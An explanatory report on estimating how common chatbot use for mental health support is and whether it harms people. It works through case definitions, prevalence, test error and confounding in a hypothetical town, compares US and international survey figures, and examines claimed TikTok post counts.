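# Measuring chatbot use for mental health support, and its harms, from posts, polls, logs and clinical records

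## What is being estimated, and the basic terms of surveillance

General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are conversational AI systems not designed as mental health products. People also talk to them about distress, symptoms, coping and emotional problems. This mental health support use is distinct from the use of products such as Woebot and Wysa, which their developers designed around particular therapeutic models. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 349 Belgians who use chatbots for support and found that nearly nine in ten turned to ChatGPT, mainly because it was always available and easy to reach. Estimates of how common such use is range from 3% to 70% of AI users, according to a 2026 review cited in that paper.

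Some users have been harmed, or seem to have been. Psychiatrists have described patients whose delusions a chatbot appeared to reinforce, and Refoua, Gigi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*, mention a teenager who took his own life after intensive exchanges with a companion chatbot. There is no agreed figure for how often such cases occur. Refoua and colleagues report that "robust epidemiological data" are not yet available even on use, which is easier to count than harm.

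### Use, outcome and cause

Public debate tends to conflate three questions: how many people use chatbots for mental health support, how many of them fare better or worse afterwards, and how much of that change the chatbot caused.

Figures for use are often treated as if they also measured benefit and harm. *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*, from the British charity Mental Health UK, combines a usage poll with a call for urgent safeguards, including independent testing of every new tool before it is put into practice. The charity may well be right to call for these, but the poll alone can't show that they are needed, because a large number of users is compatible with great benefit, great harm or very little of either.

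Opinions about chatbots do not show whether using them improves or harms mental health. Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, reported for the Pew Research Center that more Americans think chatbots hurt such people than think they help. But in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, a 2026 survey of adolescents and young adults, 91.7% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice rated the advice somewhat or very helpful. Neither finding is based on measurements of health before and after chatbot use, so people who rated the advice helpful may have been no less depressed a month later.

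Cause is harder still to establish, even when the facts of a case are well known. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his 30s who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. The chatbot had appeared to confirm his delusions and contradict medical advice, but doctors diagnosed a manic episode brought on by a drug. We cannot tell from one patient's history whether he would have been less ill, or ill for a shorter time, without the chatbot, because nobody can observe the same week without the conversations.

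### How surveillance would proceed

Public health surveillance deals with questions of this sort for whole populations. *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems*, written by German, Lee and colleagues for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), defines it as the "ongoing, systematic collection, analysis, interpretation, and dissemination of data" about a health-related event, for use in public health action. The term "health-related event" includes behaviours that promote or damage health as well as diseases, so chatbot use qualifies. However, CDC later acknowledged that the existing guidelines grew out of long experience with infections such as influenza and tuberculosis and are awkward to apply to behavioural health. Epidemiologists set up a working group to revise them.

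According to CDC's training text *Lesson 1*, an epidemiologist defines a case, counts the cases, divides by the size of the population they came from, and compares the resulting rate with that of another group or period. Counting and dividing are enough to establish use and outcomes, but establishing cause also requires the comparison.

A hypothetical town has 10,000 residents, 6,000 of whom use AI chatbots. The health department wants to measure chatbot use for mental health support, so it first needs a **case definition**, the written rule that decides whether a person or event counts. Such a rule usually states what must have happened and may add limits of time, place and person. The town might count any resident who, between 1 January and 31 December, talked to a general-purpose chatbot about their own distress, symptoms, coping or emotional problems. In this example, 1,200 residents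 truly fit the definition.

How strict the rules for counting a case should be depends on their purpose. CDC gives the example of rubella, for which a suspected case is any generalised rash that comes on suddenly. This definition catches nearly every true case, but also many cases of measles, chickenpox and drug allergy. Investigators looking for the source of a salmonella outbreak count only patients with laboratory-confirmed infections, accepting that they will undercount. Measles cases are graded as suspected, probable or confirmed.

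Chatbot harm has no settled definition. The literature review *The Parallel Consultation* treats "AI-associated psychosis" as a descriptive term for reports in which psychotic symptoms began or worsened during chatbot use, not as an established diagnosis. Researchers who want to count cases must write their own definition. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) used records from one American medical centre to sort patients' dealings with AI into neutral use, use that worsened psychosis, and delusions about AI without any documented use. The raters agreed 86.1% of the time, and a colleague resolved the disagreements.

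### Numerators, denominators and time

The **numerator** is the number of cases, and the **denominator** is the number of people or messages that could have been cases. The town's 1,200 users are 12% of its residents and 20% of its AI users, and a newspaper could correctly report either figure.

Messages are a third possible denominator, and usually a much larger one. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Bergson and colleagues compare those figures with their own count of 28 patients with psychosis-worsening chatbot use among 215,712 who received mental health care, or 0.013%. They write that the two estimates converge, but the estimates measure such different things that they could match or differ by accident. OpenAI counted signs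 of an emergency, whatever the cause, among everyone who used the product in one week. The hospital team counted documented worsening linked to a chatbot among patients whose notes spanned more than three years.

**Prevalence** is the share of a population that has a condition or behaviour at a given moment or within a stated period. **Incidence** is the number of new cases over a stated time. Suppose 900 of the town's 10,000 residents already use a chatbot for emotional support on 1 January, and during the year 300 more start and 300 of the others stop. Prevalence is 9% on 1 January and 12% over the whole year, since 1,200 residents used a chatbot this way at some point. The incidence calculation leaves the 900 existing users out of the denominator because they cannot become new users, which gives 300 out of 9,100, or 3.3% a year.

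The two measures are connected. In a stable population, and where prevalence is below about 10%, Health Knowledge's *Measures of disease frequency and disease burden*, a British training text, gives the approximation

prevalence = incidence × average duration.

If residents keep up the habit for three years on average, the formula gives a prevalence of 3.3% × 3, or about 10%, close to the true 9%. When a survey reports that prevalence has doubled, the cause can be that twice as many people start each year, or that the same number start and continue for twice as long. Longer use would matter a good deal to anyone worried about dependence.

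### Errors in finding cases

So far the health department has known who the 1,200 are. In practice it would rely on a test, perhaps a survey question or a program that reads conversations, and every test makes mistakes. **Sensitivity** is the share of true cases that a test detects. **Specificity** is the share of non-cases that it correctly rules out. **Positive predictive value** is the share of those it flags that are true cases.

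In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify conversations about mental health and checked its classifications against those of human reviewers on a random sample of 370. This gave realistic values of 87% for sensitivity, 95% for specificity and 67% for positive predictive value.

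If the department tested the town's residents, instead of conversations, with the same sensitivity and specificity, it would find 1,044 of the 1,200 users and miss 156. It would correctly clear 8,360 of the 8,800 non-users and wrongly flag 440. The department would therefore count 1,484 users, about a quarter too many, and 70% of the people it flagged would be users.

That is tolerable, but an equally good test can produce a large overcount when the thing it looks for is rare. If the department used one to look for the ten residents whose psychosis worsened while they were using a chatbot, it would find about nine of them. It would also flag 5% of the other 9,990, or roughly 500 people. Fewer than 2% of the flagged residents would be true cases, so reporting the number flagged would overstate the harm about fiftyfold.

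### From difference to cause

Suppose next that the department follows everyone for the year and finds that 120 of the 1,200 users (10%) end it with worse symptoms than they began with, as do 440 of the 8,800 non-users (5%). The glossary of CDC's *Principles of Epidemiology in Public Health Practice, Third Edition*, defines two measures that can be computed from these figures. The excess risk is the risk among exposed people minus the risk among unexposed people, here five percentage points. The attributable proportion is the share of cases among exposed people that can be attributed to the exposure, here half, so by this calculation chatbots made 60 residents worse.

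The calculation is valid only if users and non-users were otherwise alike, which is unlikely because people who seek support tend to need it. Grouping the town's residents by how they felt in January gives a different result.

| State on 1 January | Users who got worse | Non-users who got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Already distressed | 112 of 800 (14%) | 308 of 2,200 (14%) |
| Not distressed | 8 of 400 (2%) | 132 of 6,600 (2%) |
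| All residents | 120 of 1,200 (10%) | 440 of 8,800 (5%) |

Each row compares similar people, and within each row users and non-users have the same risk. Users did worse overall only because two-thirds of them were already distressed, compared with a quarter of non-users. Epidemiologists call this **confounding**, in which a third variable related to both the exposure and the outcome distorts the association between them. The invented figures show no sign of average harm, but they would be the same if chatbots had harmed some residents and helped an equal number. Confounding can also hide a real harm, for instance if users were generally richer or better supported than non-users.

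### Whom each source covers

Six kinds of evidence bear on these questions, and each would draw on a different part of the town.

Social media posts come from residents who use a chatbot and choose to write about it in public. *It Listens Better Than My Therapist* (2025) argues for them as a record of how people "organically describe AI chatbots in real-world situations". Surveys cover people who agree to answer, including some who may have told nobody else about their chatbot use. Usage logs contain the conversations of people on a particular service, or of people who let others collect their chats, as with the 620,699 ChatGPT conversations that McBain and colleagues took from a public collection. Logs contain nothing about residents who use a different product instead, and little about what happened to anyone after the conversation ended.

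Harm reports cover people whose trouble was serious enough that a relative, doctor or journalist noticed it and suspected the chatbot. These cases are useful for forming hypotheses. However, *Characterizing the spiral*, a narrative review of AI-associated delusions, found that most involved no structured psychiatric assessment and that none has established that a chatbot caused the delusions.

Clinical records have better diagnoses but cover fewer people. A resident appears in them as a chatbot user only after seeking care and mentioning the chatbot to a clinician who then writes it down. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, 63.3% of those who had used a chatbot for mental health advice had told no one. At that rate, about 760 of the town's 1,200 users would be missing from the records. Bernaerts and colleagues found that even among the 42 Belgian student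 users who were or had been in psychological treatment, 35 had not told their therapist.

Trials cover volunteers who meet the entry criteria. Researchers randomly assign them to a chatbot or a comparison group, so distressed people should be split about evenly between the two, which deals with the problem in the table above. But the chatbot tested may differ from the ones people use. The first randomised trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot, a four-week study of Dartmouth College's Therabot, found reductions in symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Therabot's developers had trained it on cognitive behavioural techniques, so the results may not apply to ChatGPT.

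### Who relies on the figures

The published range of 3% to 70% would mean between 180 and 4,200 of the town's 6,000 AI users. A local clinic would have a handful of these people as patients at the lower figure, while at the higher one they would probably be a large share of its patients. Bergson and colleagues already think routine questions about AI use are warranted in psychiatric appointments. How much time clinicians outside psychiatry should spend on them depends partly on the true figure.

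Uncertainty about the number of users also makes any estimate of risk uncertain. Suppose the department learns of six residents harmed by chatbot use. That is one in 30 users if the town has 180, but one in 700 if it has 4,200. At the higher rate, a regulator might reasonably consider restricting the practice.

Regulators and companies have a stake in the definitions as well as the totals. McBain and colleagues point out that duties of care and thresholds for safety testing depend on whether anyone recognises a conversation as being about mental health. They want standard reporting so that researchers, clinicians and regulators can compare chatbots and track changes as companies release new models. A company deciding how readily its chatbot should refer users to a crisis line has the same problem as the town's health department. When an emergency is rare, most of the people a sensitive detector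 interrupts will not be in one.

A court hearing a claim that a chatbot injured a particular person has to decide whether the chatbot caused that injury, and the number of users in the country is nearly irrelevant to that decision. The useful population figure would be the rate of the same illness among chatbot users compared with the rate among similar people who never used one.

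## What counts as using a chatbot for mental health support

The town's health department wrote one case definition and counted 1,200 users. Real pollsters each use their own definition, and their results in the United States alone range from one adult in ten to more than one in two. The definitions differ in the activity that counts as use, the period covered and the group in which the share is calculated.

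### The activity

Two American polls from early 2026 show how much the result depends on the activity named in the question. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, conducted from 17 to 23 February, in which one in ten said they ever use chatbots "for emotional support or advice". The health policy organisation KFF (2026) began interviewing 1,343 adults the day after Pew finished, and found that 16% had turned to AI in the past year for information or advice about their mental health or emotional wellbeing. Pew's margin of error is 1.6 percentage points and KFF's is 3, so the six-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

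KFF's follow-up questions suggest a better explanation. Of all adults, 11% had used a chatbot to look up symptoms or general information about a mental health condition, 11% to get advice or coping skills, 10% to compare treatments, 7% for help deciding whether to see a professional, and 9% to talk through personal concerns as they might with a companion. Someone who asks a chatbot about the symptoms of depression belongs in KFF's count but may not think of the exchange as emotional support. The 9% who talked through concerns are close to Pew's 10%, so the two polls may well agree about the activity they both cover. The town's definition, which includes talk about symptoms and coping, is closer to KFF's.

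The choice of what to count can matter even more within a single survey. *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support* (Bodner, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a review of such surveys, includes one that covered 1,000 British children aged 9 to 17. Its figures were 23% for seeking advice, 16% for wanting a friend and 3% for emotional help or therapy.

Surveys with looser wording tend to report much higher figures. George Mason University's *New survey explores the promise and peril of using AI* (2025) reports that 53.6% of 507 American adults use AI to help manage "stress, anxiety, or other mental health needs". Someone who asks a chatbot to plan an overcrowded week could truthfully say yes to that. But wording can't explain all of the variation between surveys. Bodner and colleagues also list a survey of 1,000 adults by the Bipartisan Policy Center, an American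 think tank, which began two days after George Mason's ended. It found 15% using AI for help with mental health or wellbeing, a similarly loose description. Much of the difference probably comes from who answered, since George Mason recruited through a marketplace of online survey suppliers.

The insurer AXA and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 19,000 adults in 18 countries in January and February 2026. AXA's *Mental health* (2026) reports that 61% already use AI for "mental health matters", and its headline refers to people turning to AI for "psychological support". Ipsos' *AXA Mind Health Report 2026* (2026) reports that 63% in the same survey have used AI in relation to their "mind health". AXA's summary, *5 things you need to know about mental health in 2026* (2026), reports that 63% use AI to find advice and information. None of the three explains the two-point difference. The differences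 in description are more serious, because someone who once used AI to look up burnout was not necessarily seeking psychological support from it.

For the UK, AXA UK's *AXA Mind Health Report finds the UK ranks as having the worst* (2026) gives 46% for turning to AI for mental health support and 33% for using it to self-manage mental health. The poll for Mental Health UK a few months earlier found 37%.

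Definitions may also affect who appears to be a user. In the Mental Health UK poll, 42% of men and 33% of women had used chatbots for their mental health. Pew found women slightly more likely than men to use them for emotional support or advice. The countries and samples also differ, so wording may not be the reason. But a charity deciding whether chatbots reach men who avoid other help would draw opposite conclusions from the two polls.

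### The recall window

If the definition stays the same, a longer time window can only add people, because anyone who used a chatbot for support last week has also done so in the past year. In November 2025, the American research organisation RAND asked people aged 12 to 21 whether they had ever sought mental health advice from a chatbot, and how often. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* reports that 19.2% had. Multiplying that share by the reported frequencies gives about 8.2% of all young people seeking advice at least monthly, 3.2% at least weekly and 1.1% daily or almost daily.

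AXA's survey shows a similar drop. In it, 61% or 63% have used AI for mental health at all, while Daily Tribune's *More Filipinos turn to AI for mental health support* (2026) reports that 21% worldwide regularly use it to manage their mental health. The 21% figure covers both a narrower frequency and a narrower activity, so the two effects can't be separated.

Pew asked whether people "ever use" chatbots for emotional support, without specifying a time period. Because the question is in the present tense, someone who tried this twice last summer and then gave up might reasonably answer no, but would count in KFF's past-year figure. Some of the gap between 10% and 16% could therefore come from timing, though the published results do not show how much.

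Surveys that ask about a shorter period sometimes report more use. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues asked 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49 on how many days in a typical week they use generative AI or chatbots to "discuss or deal with your mental health concerns", and 35.2% said at least one. KFF's figures for a whole year were lower, at 28% for ages 18 to 29 and 18% for ages 30 to 49. A year can't have fewer users than one of its weeks, so something other than the time period must have raised the weekly figure. The wording may have raised it, because Ueda and colleagues told respondents that mental health concerns included personal difficulties. The sample may also have raised it, because it came from a commercial online panel. The researchers did not weight it to match the population, and they warn against treating their percentages as national estimates.

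### The base

Pew gives its result for emotional support in two forms, 10% of adults and 20% of chatbot users. The link between them is

share of all adults = share of adults who use chatbots × share of chatbot users who seek support.

Pew found that 49% of adults use chatbots, so 20% of chatbot users is about 10% of adults (49% × 20% = 9.8%). Dividing by 49% converts a share of adults into a share of chatbot users, so KFF's 16% of adults is about 33% of chatbot users (16 ÷ 49).

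Dividing KFF's 16% by the 49% of adults who use chatbots gives 33% of users, but this assumes that everyone in the 16% uses chatbots. KFF asked about "AI tools or chatbots", so some of them may have only read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which Pew found 60% of adults read. If so, 33% is too high. Both percentages also have to describe the same group. Pew found that 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots and about 20% use them for emotional support or advice, which is roughly 30% of users in that age group. Dividing that 20% by the national 49% would have given 41%.

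The table converts four American results this way. The last column shows each result divided by Pew's figure for chatbot use in the same age group, which is 49% for all adults and 63% for those under 50.

| Survey | Activity | Period | Share of people surveyed | Implied share of chatbot users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues (Pew) | Emotional support or advice | "Ever use" | 10% | 20% |
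| KFF | Information or advice about mental health or emotional wellbeing | Past year | 16% | 33% |
| Ueda and colleagues | Discussing or dealing with mental health concerns | Typical week | 35.2% (ages 18–49) | 56% |
| George Mason University | Managing stress, anxiety or other mental health needs | None stated | 53.6% | 109% |

The last figure can't be the share of the population that uses chatbots for mental health, because it is higher than the share that uses chatbots for any purpose. Either George Mason's respondents counted other kinds of AI, such as wellness apps, or they used AI far more than the population does, or both. Pew found that about 24% of adults use a chatbot daily for any purpose, while 15% of George Mason's respondents use AI daily for their mental health alone.

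Some studies cover only people with a mental health condition. Bodner and colleagues list one, a survey of 499 Americans, in which 49% of those who used large language models, the technology behind chatbots, used them for mental health support. Pew's figure for chatbot use is also 49%, by coincidence. If one chatbot user in five has a condition, those users would contribute 9.8 percentage points (49% × 20%) to the rate among all users. Pew's overall rate of 20% would then be reached if about 13% of the other users sought mental health support from chatbots. The two surveys are therefore compatible, but quoting 49% as the rate for all AI users would overstate it more than twofold.

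### A pooled estimate of 27%

Bodner and colleagues tried to derive a single figure from this literature. In August 2025 they searched Google, Google Scholar and PubMed for phrases such as "AI therapy" and followed the references of what they found (snowball searching). They repeated the process in April 2026. They found 13 records that met their criteria the first time and six more the second. They ruled out a conventional systematic review because the field has no agreed definitions and many surveys appear outside journals without basic details of their methods.

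They excluded preprints, surveys from before 2024, and questions that asked about romantic or sexual roleplay or combined physical with mental health. They sorted the terms in the remaining surveys into therapy, emotional support (including companionship) and wellness support, and counted all three as mental health support. They conclude that about 27% of AI users have used AI for mental health support, or 30% without weighting. They say an exact estimate is impossible and attribute much of the difficulty to inconsistent definitions.

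It is also unclear what the 27% is a share of. The review describes it as a share of AI users, but its table of surveys includes figures with many other bases. KFF's 16% is a share of all American adults. RAND's 13.1%, from early 2025, is a share of all people aged 12 to 21, whether or not they use AI. The 49% is a share of language model users with a mental health condition. The security company Norton's 36% is the share of parents who said their child used AI for emotional support or companionship. The polling company SurveyMonkey's 23% applies only to millennials, and the same survey found 8% among baby boomers. The review acknowledges in its notes that surveys "may not reference the same whole", but it doesn't convert the figures to a common base before using them in its calculation.

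The table lists 18 surveys, and the simple average of their percentages is about 30%. Weighting each by the number of people surveyed gives about 29%, so the published 27% must use somewhat different weights or inputs, which the article does not give. Three surveys account for about two-thirds of the weight: SurveyMonkey's, Norton's and one by the market research firm Kantar. SurveyMonkey's alone accounts for more than a third, because its figure covers one generation but is weighted by all 25,030 respondents. If its figure for all adults were 15%, which is only a guess, using it would lower the pooled estimate by three points.

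The review by Bodner and colleagues reports average rates of 36% for adults, 21% for youth and 12.3% for university students. KFF and Pew each asked adults of all ages the same question, and both found that the youngest were the most likely to use AI in this way. The review's averages show the opposite pattern, most likely because its surveys of adults used looser questions than its surveys of young people, or different samples.

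The pooled estimate of 27% changes by a factor of about two depending on whether it refers to chatbot users or all adults. In the United States, 27% of chatbot users would be 13% of adults, while 27% of adults would be 55% of chatbot users. As a share of users, 27% falls between Pew's 20% and the 33% implied by KFF, so it may not be far wrong for the United States. But those two surveys are better evidence than the pooled average, because each has one question and a known base.

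The often-quoted range of 3% to 70% of AI users comes from the same review and has the same problem. For the lower end, Bodner and colleagues cite a study in which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, classed 2.9% of conversations as affective, meaning they concerned emotional or personal matters. Because this is a share of conversations, it would still be 2.9% if every user had sought support in one of 35 conversations. For the upper end, they cite a survey of American teenagers by the non-profit Common Sense Media, but their own table gives its result for emotional or mental health support as 12%. We can therefore learn little from the range about how far estimates of the same behaviour disagree.

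### How much of RAND's increase is real

Changes in definition should matter less when one organisation repeats its own survey. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) announced that use for mental health advice had risen by more than 40% in the "past year", from the 13.1% reported in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) to 19.2%. The surveys were only eight or nine months apart, the first in February and March 2025 and the second that November, and several other things changed between them.

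| | February–March 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings named in the question | Sad, angry or nervous | Sad, angry, nervous or stressed |
| Examples given | ChatGPT, Gemini, My AI | The same, plus Character.AI and Meta AI |
| Source of respondents | RAND's American Life Panel and Ipsos's KnowledgePanel | RAND's American Life Panel |
| Responses | 1,058 of 2,125 (49.8%) | 1,009 of 1,727 (58.4%) |
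| Weighted share aged 12–14, 15–17 and 18–21 | 30%, 33%, 37% | 20%, 40%, 40% |
| Ever sought mental health advice | 13.1% | 19.2% |
| The same, ages 18–21 only | 22.2% | 24.1% |
| Sought it monthly or more, among users | 65.5% | 42.8% |

Sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the 6.1-point rise. A simple calculation gives a margin of error for the difference of about three points either way, and allowing for the weighting might widen it to four or five.

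The new wording is the most obvious possible explanation. Stress is common among people with exams and first jobs, and a student who has asked ChatGPT how to cope with a deadline could answer no to the first question and yes to the second. The two added names, particularly Character.AI, which people use for companionship, may also have helped some respondents remember their use. The researchers describe the wording as "slightly different". Their list of limitations quotes the older phrase, without "stressed", though their account of the method and RAND's announcement both include the word.

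The change of panel could have raised or lowered the figure. Both panels recruit from random samples of households, but their members may differ in habits that the weights don't capture, as may the extra people who replied in the second round. Comparing only American Life Panel members across the two rounds would rule out differences between the panels as a cause.

The effect of age is easier to estimate. Respondents aged 12 to 14 use chatbots for advice least, and their weighted share of the sample fell from 30% to 20% between the surveys. In the second survey, 23 of 229 of them (10%) were users, compared with 83 of 448 respondents aged 15 to 17 (18.5%). With the first survey's age mix, these rates and the published 24.1% for ages 18 to 21 give about 18% overall, so the older sample explains roughly one point of the rise.

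Most of the remainder comes from the under-18s. The published totals imply that use doubled at ages 12 to 17, from about 8% to about 16%, but rose by only 1.9 points at ages 18 to 21. The first survey had just 147 respondents in the older group, so the true change could have been a fall of several points or a rise of ten. Other surveys of teenagers found rates between RAND's two figures for minors. Common Sense Media found 12% in April and May 2025, and *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) reports the same percentage from Pew. These surveys worded their questions differently from RAND's, but they give some reason to think that RAND's first figure for this age group was a little low, or its second a little high.

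Among users, the share seeking advice at least monthly fell from 65.5% to 42.8%. Among all young people, the share who were monthly users barely changed, going from 8.6% to 8.2%. The entire increase was among those who use chatbots for this purpose less than once a month, whose share rose from 4.5% to 11%. This could be because many young people had recently tried it for the first time, or because a looser question had picked up people who once asked for help with stress.

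Some of the increase is still likely to be real. A later poll by KFF (2026) found that the share of American adults using AI for health information at least monthly rose from 17% to 29% in two years. Pew found that the share of adults who use ChatGPT rose from 34% to 44% between early 2025 and early 2026, although it had also changed its question. If young people's use of chatbots for mental health advice had grown at the same pace as ChatGPT use, 13.1% would have become about 16% by November. On that rough assumption, a little under half of RAND's increase is real, and the proportion would be higher if seeking advice has spread faster than chatbot use overall. RAND could measure the effect of the new wording in its next survey by asking a random half of respondents the old question and the rest the new one.

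## What post counts and hashtags measure

A count of social media posts about using ChatGPT as a therapist doesn't show how many people use it that way, though news outlets have cited such counts as evidence that huge numbers do. Many users probably never post about it, and many posts come from people who have never used a chatbot this way. Unlike a poll, a post count has no known number of respondents and no set question.

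### From users to posts

Five quantities determine how many posts a search returns:

posts counted = (users × share of users who post × posts per poster × share of those posts that the search finds) + false matches.

False matches are posts that the search returns although they do not describe the writer's own use of a chatbot for mental health support. They include advertisements, jokes, news clips and the opinions of people who have never used a chatbot this way.

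Usually an analyst knows only the total number of posts. In the table below, a search returns 10,000 posts a month in each of two invented countries, but one has a hundred times as many users as the other.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| People using a chatbot for support | 40,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Share who post about it that month | 10% | 0.2% |
| Posts per poster | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Posts written | 10,000 | 12,000 |
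| Share of those the search finds | 90% | 50% |
| True matches | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| False matches | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Posts counted | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Post counts differ from actual use mainly because not all users post. The share who do is hard to measure and probably small, since the subject is so private. Most of the young users in RAND's survey had told no one about their use, though some may have posted anonymously.

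Post counts also depend on the search terms. Luo, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Shaping ChatGPT into my Digital Therapist*, searched Reddit for posts containing the word "ChatGPT", so they would have missed someone who wrote only about "Claude" or "my AI". Broader terms would miss fewer people but pick up more irrelevant posts. Hashtag and keyword searches often return many of these, according to *Generative artificial intelligence and machine learning methods to screen social media content*, which demonstrates software for filtering them out.

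A count could still track growth in use, but not its level, if the other four quantities held steady. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu from web searches, depended on a similar assumption. This assumption is hard to satisfy because social media companies keep changing their products. The Daily Dot reported that, from July 2025, TikTok users found they could no longer put more than five hashtags on a post. Someone who used to add ten, including one for ChatGPT and one for therapy, would have to drop five, possibly including those two. A hashtag count could therefore have fallen that summer even if people used chatbots, and talked about them, as much as before.

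### The claim of 16.7 million TikTok posts

The best-known count is in *Is your therapist AI?*, a story that the Houston television station FOX 26 published on 25 May 2025. According to the story, 16.7 million posts from TikTok users discussed using ChatGPT as a therapist "in March alone". The station credits other statistics in the story to a healthcare software company and a British charity, but gives no source for this one. Searches for the number lead only to reprints of the story.

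A similar figure appeared in Britain that September. *NHS urges young people not to use ‘harmful’ AI chatbots as therapist* (Watling, 2025), published in The Independent, reported that researchers had found more than 17 million TikTok posts about using ChatGPT as a substitute for therapy. The article does not name the researchers or give the period. DESIblitz's *NHS Warns Young People to Stop Using Chatbots for Therapy* describes the 17 million posts as "showing people using ChatGPT as a therapist", which is a stronger claim than saying that the posts discussed it.

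The American and British figures are hard to reconcile if the first was a monthly count. At March's pace, TikTok users would have added more than 80 million posts by the end of August. The figures, 16.7 million in spring and just over 17 million in September, look more like running totals of all posts that had ever matched some search. The British figure may instead be only a careless rounding of the American one, in which case it adds no information.

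Another check is to compare the claim with the total number of posts on TikTok. Steel, Schirmer and colleagues (2025) estimated that people published 117 million posts in a single day. According to Fast Company Middle East, the researchers worked out how TikTok assigns identification numbers to videos, then used that method to collect nearly every post from one hour on 10 April 2024, plus one minute from each hour of a full day. At 117 million a day, March would have about 3.6 billion posts, and 16.7 million would be one in every 217.

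TikTok may have been much busier by 2025. The Express Tribune's *TikTok removed nearly 25m Pakistani videos in early 2025* (2025) reports that, by the company's own figures, TikTok took down about 211 million videos in the first quarter, or 0.9% of uploads. That implies about 23 billion uploads in the quarter and 8 billion in March, so the claimed posts would be about one in 480 of March's uploads.

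Either share would be remarkably high for a platform that covers every subject in dozens of languages. In *Like a Therapist, But Not*, Aghakhani and Rezapour (2026) searched Reddit communities devoted to mental health and found that about one post in 570 described using AI for support. If the TikTok claim were true, the subject would have been more common on TikTok as a whole than in those communities. The comparison is rough, since the Reddit figure averages nearly three years and the share was probably higher by March 2025. Even so, the share should be much higher in mental health communities than on TikTok, so 16.7 million is very unlikely to be a correct count of relevant posts for that month.

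The figure of 16.7 million might be a count of views. That many views would be unremarkable, since one video on the subject had reached 10.9 million by 6 March. TikTok's hashtag pages used to show the total views of the tagged videos, and *TikTok removes views from hashtags* (CCDH) describes how campaigners relied on those totals. But *TikTok removes feature that critics used to study Israel-Gaza war videos* (Harwell, 2024) reported that hashtag searches now showed only the number of posts. Anyone who looked up a hashtag in spring 2025 would therefore have seen a post count, although they could still have added up the views of individual videos.

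A running total of keyword or hashtag matches fits the evidence best. Such a total would count posts, grow slowly from month to month, and include every video with the tag, whatever its subject. Nobody can confirm this explanation without the search terms, but researchers could test the claim itself by reading 10,000 random TikTok posts from March 2025. If the claim is right, about 20 to 46 of them should discuss ChatGPT as a therapist.

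### A TikTok search from the same month

For the study *It Listens Better Than My Therapist*, Anna-Carolina Haensch of LMU Munich searched TikTok from a new account on 3 March 2025, using the phrases "chatgpt therapist", "chatbot therapist", "AI therapist" and "LLM therapist" (large language model). Haensch went through the results for each phrase until she had found ten unrelated videos. This left 85 relevant videos.

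Some of the unrelated videos were about chatbots or mental health but not both. Others appeared because of hashtag farming, in which people add popular hashtags to videos on other subjects to attract viewers.

The small number of videos does not disprove the claim of 16.7 million. Haensch's stopping rule capped the collection, no matter how many relevant videos appeared further down the lists. Haensch also searched on the third day of the month, using four English phrases. A video captioned "me telling chat about my breakup" would match none of them.

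The four searches, with ten unrelated videos each, returned up to 40 irrelevant videos and 85 relevant ones. So as many as a third of the videos were off the subject, even near the top of the results, where a search engine normally puts its best matches. An automated count of millions of videos would include far more lower-ranked results, with nobody checking them.

Haensch's figures also show that total views are a poor guide to how many people do something. Among the 83 videos with comments, views ranged from 396 to 10.9 million, with a median of 11,724 and a mean of 422,200. The mean is 36 times the median because a few videos went viral. The 83 videos had about 35 million views in total, nearly a third of them from a single video. If TikTok hadn't recommended that video, the total would have been about 11 million lower, with no change in how many people confide in ChatGPT. An earlier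 study from the same university found that views were similarly concentrated. The Decoder reported that the hundred most popular English videos tagged #ChatGPT had 250 million of the hashtag's 1.3 billion views, and 53% of the hundred were promotional.

The comments come closer to evidence of use. Haensch trained a language model on 800 hand-labelled examples and used it to classify 9,923 comments. The model classed 1,950 of them (19.65%) as describing the writer's own use of AI for mental health support. This share isn't comparable to Pew's finding that 20% of American chatbot users seek emotional support, because Haensch's denominator includes comments that consist of an emoji or a friend's username. Among the 3,423 comments that expressed some attitude to AI as a mental health tool, 1,945 (57%) described personal use.

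Both percentages are shares of comments, and one person can comment many times. The commenters had all come across a video about AI therapy and chosen to respond. The most discussed of the 83 videos had 6,046 comments, about a quarter of the total. Haensch warns that the results do not show how many people in the general population use AI in this way. They do show that, by early March 2025, these videos had drawn well over a thousand comments from people who said they had.

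### The Harvard Business Review ranking

Another widely quoted finding comes from a ranking based on what people say about using AI. In *Harvard Business Review* in April 2025, Marc Zao-Sanders ranked a hundred uses of generative AI and put "therapy/companionship" first, up from second the year before. BACP, the professional body for British counsellors, called this the "number one use for AI" in its journal. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, said that people use generative AI for therapy and companionship more than for any other reason.

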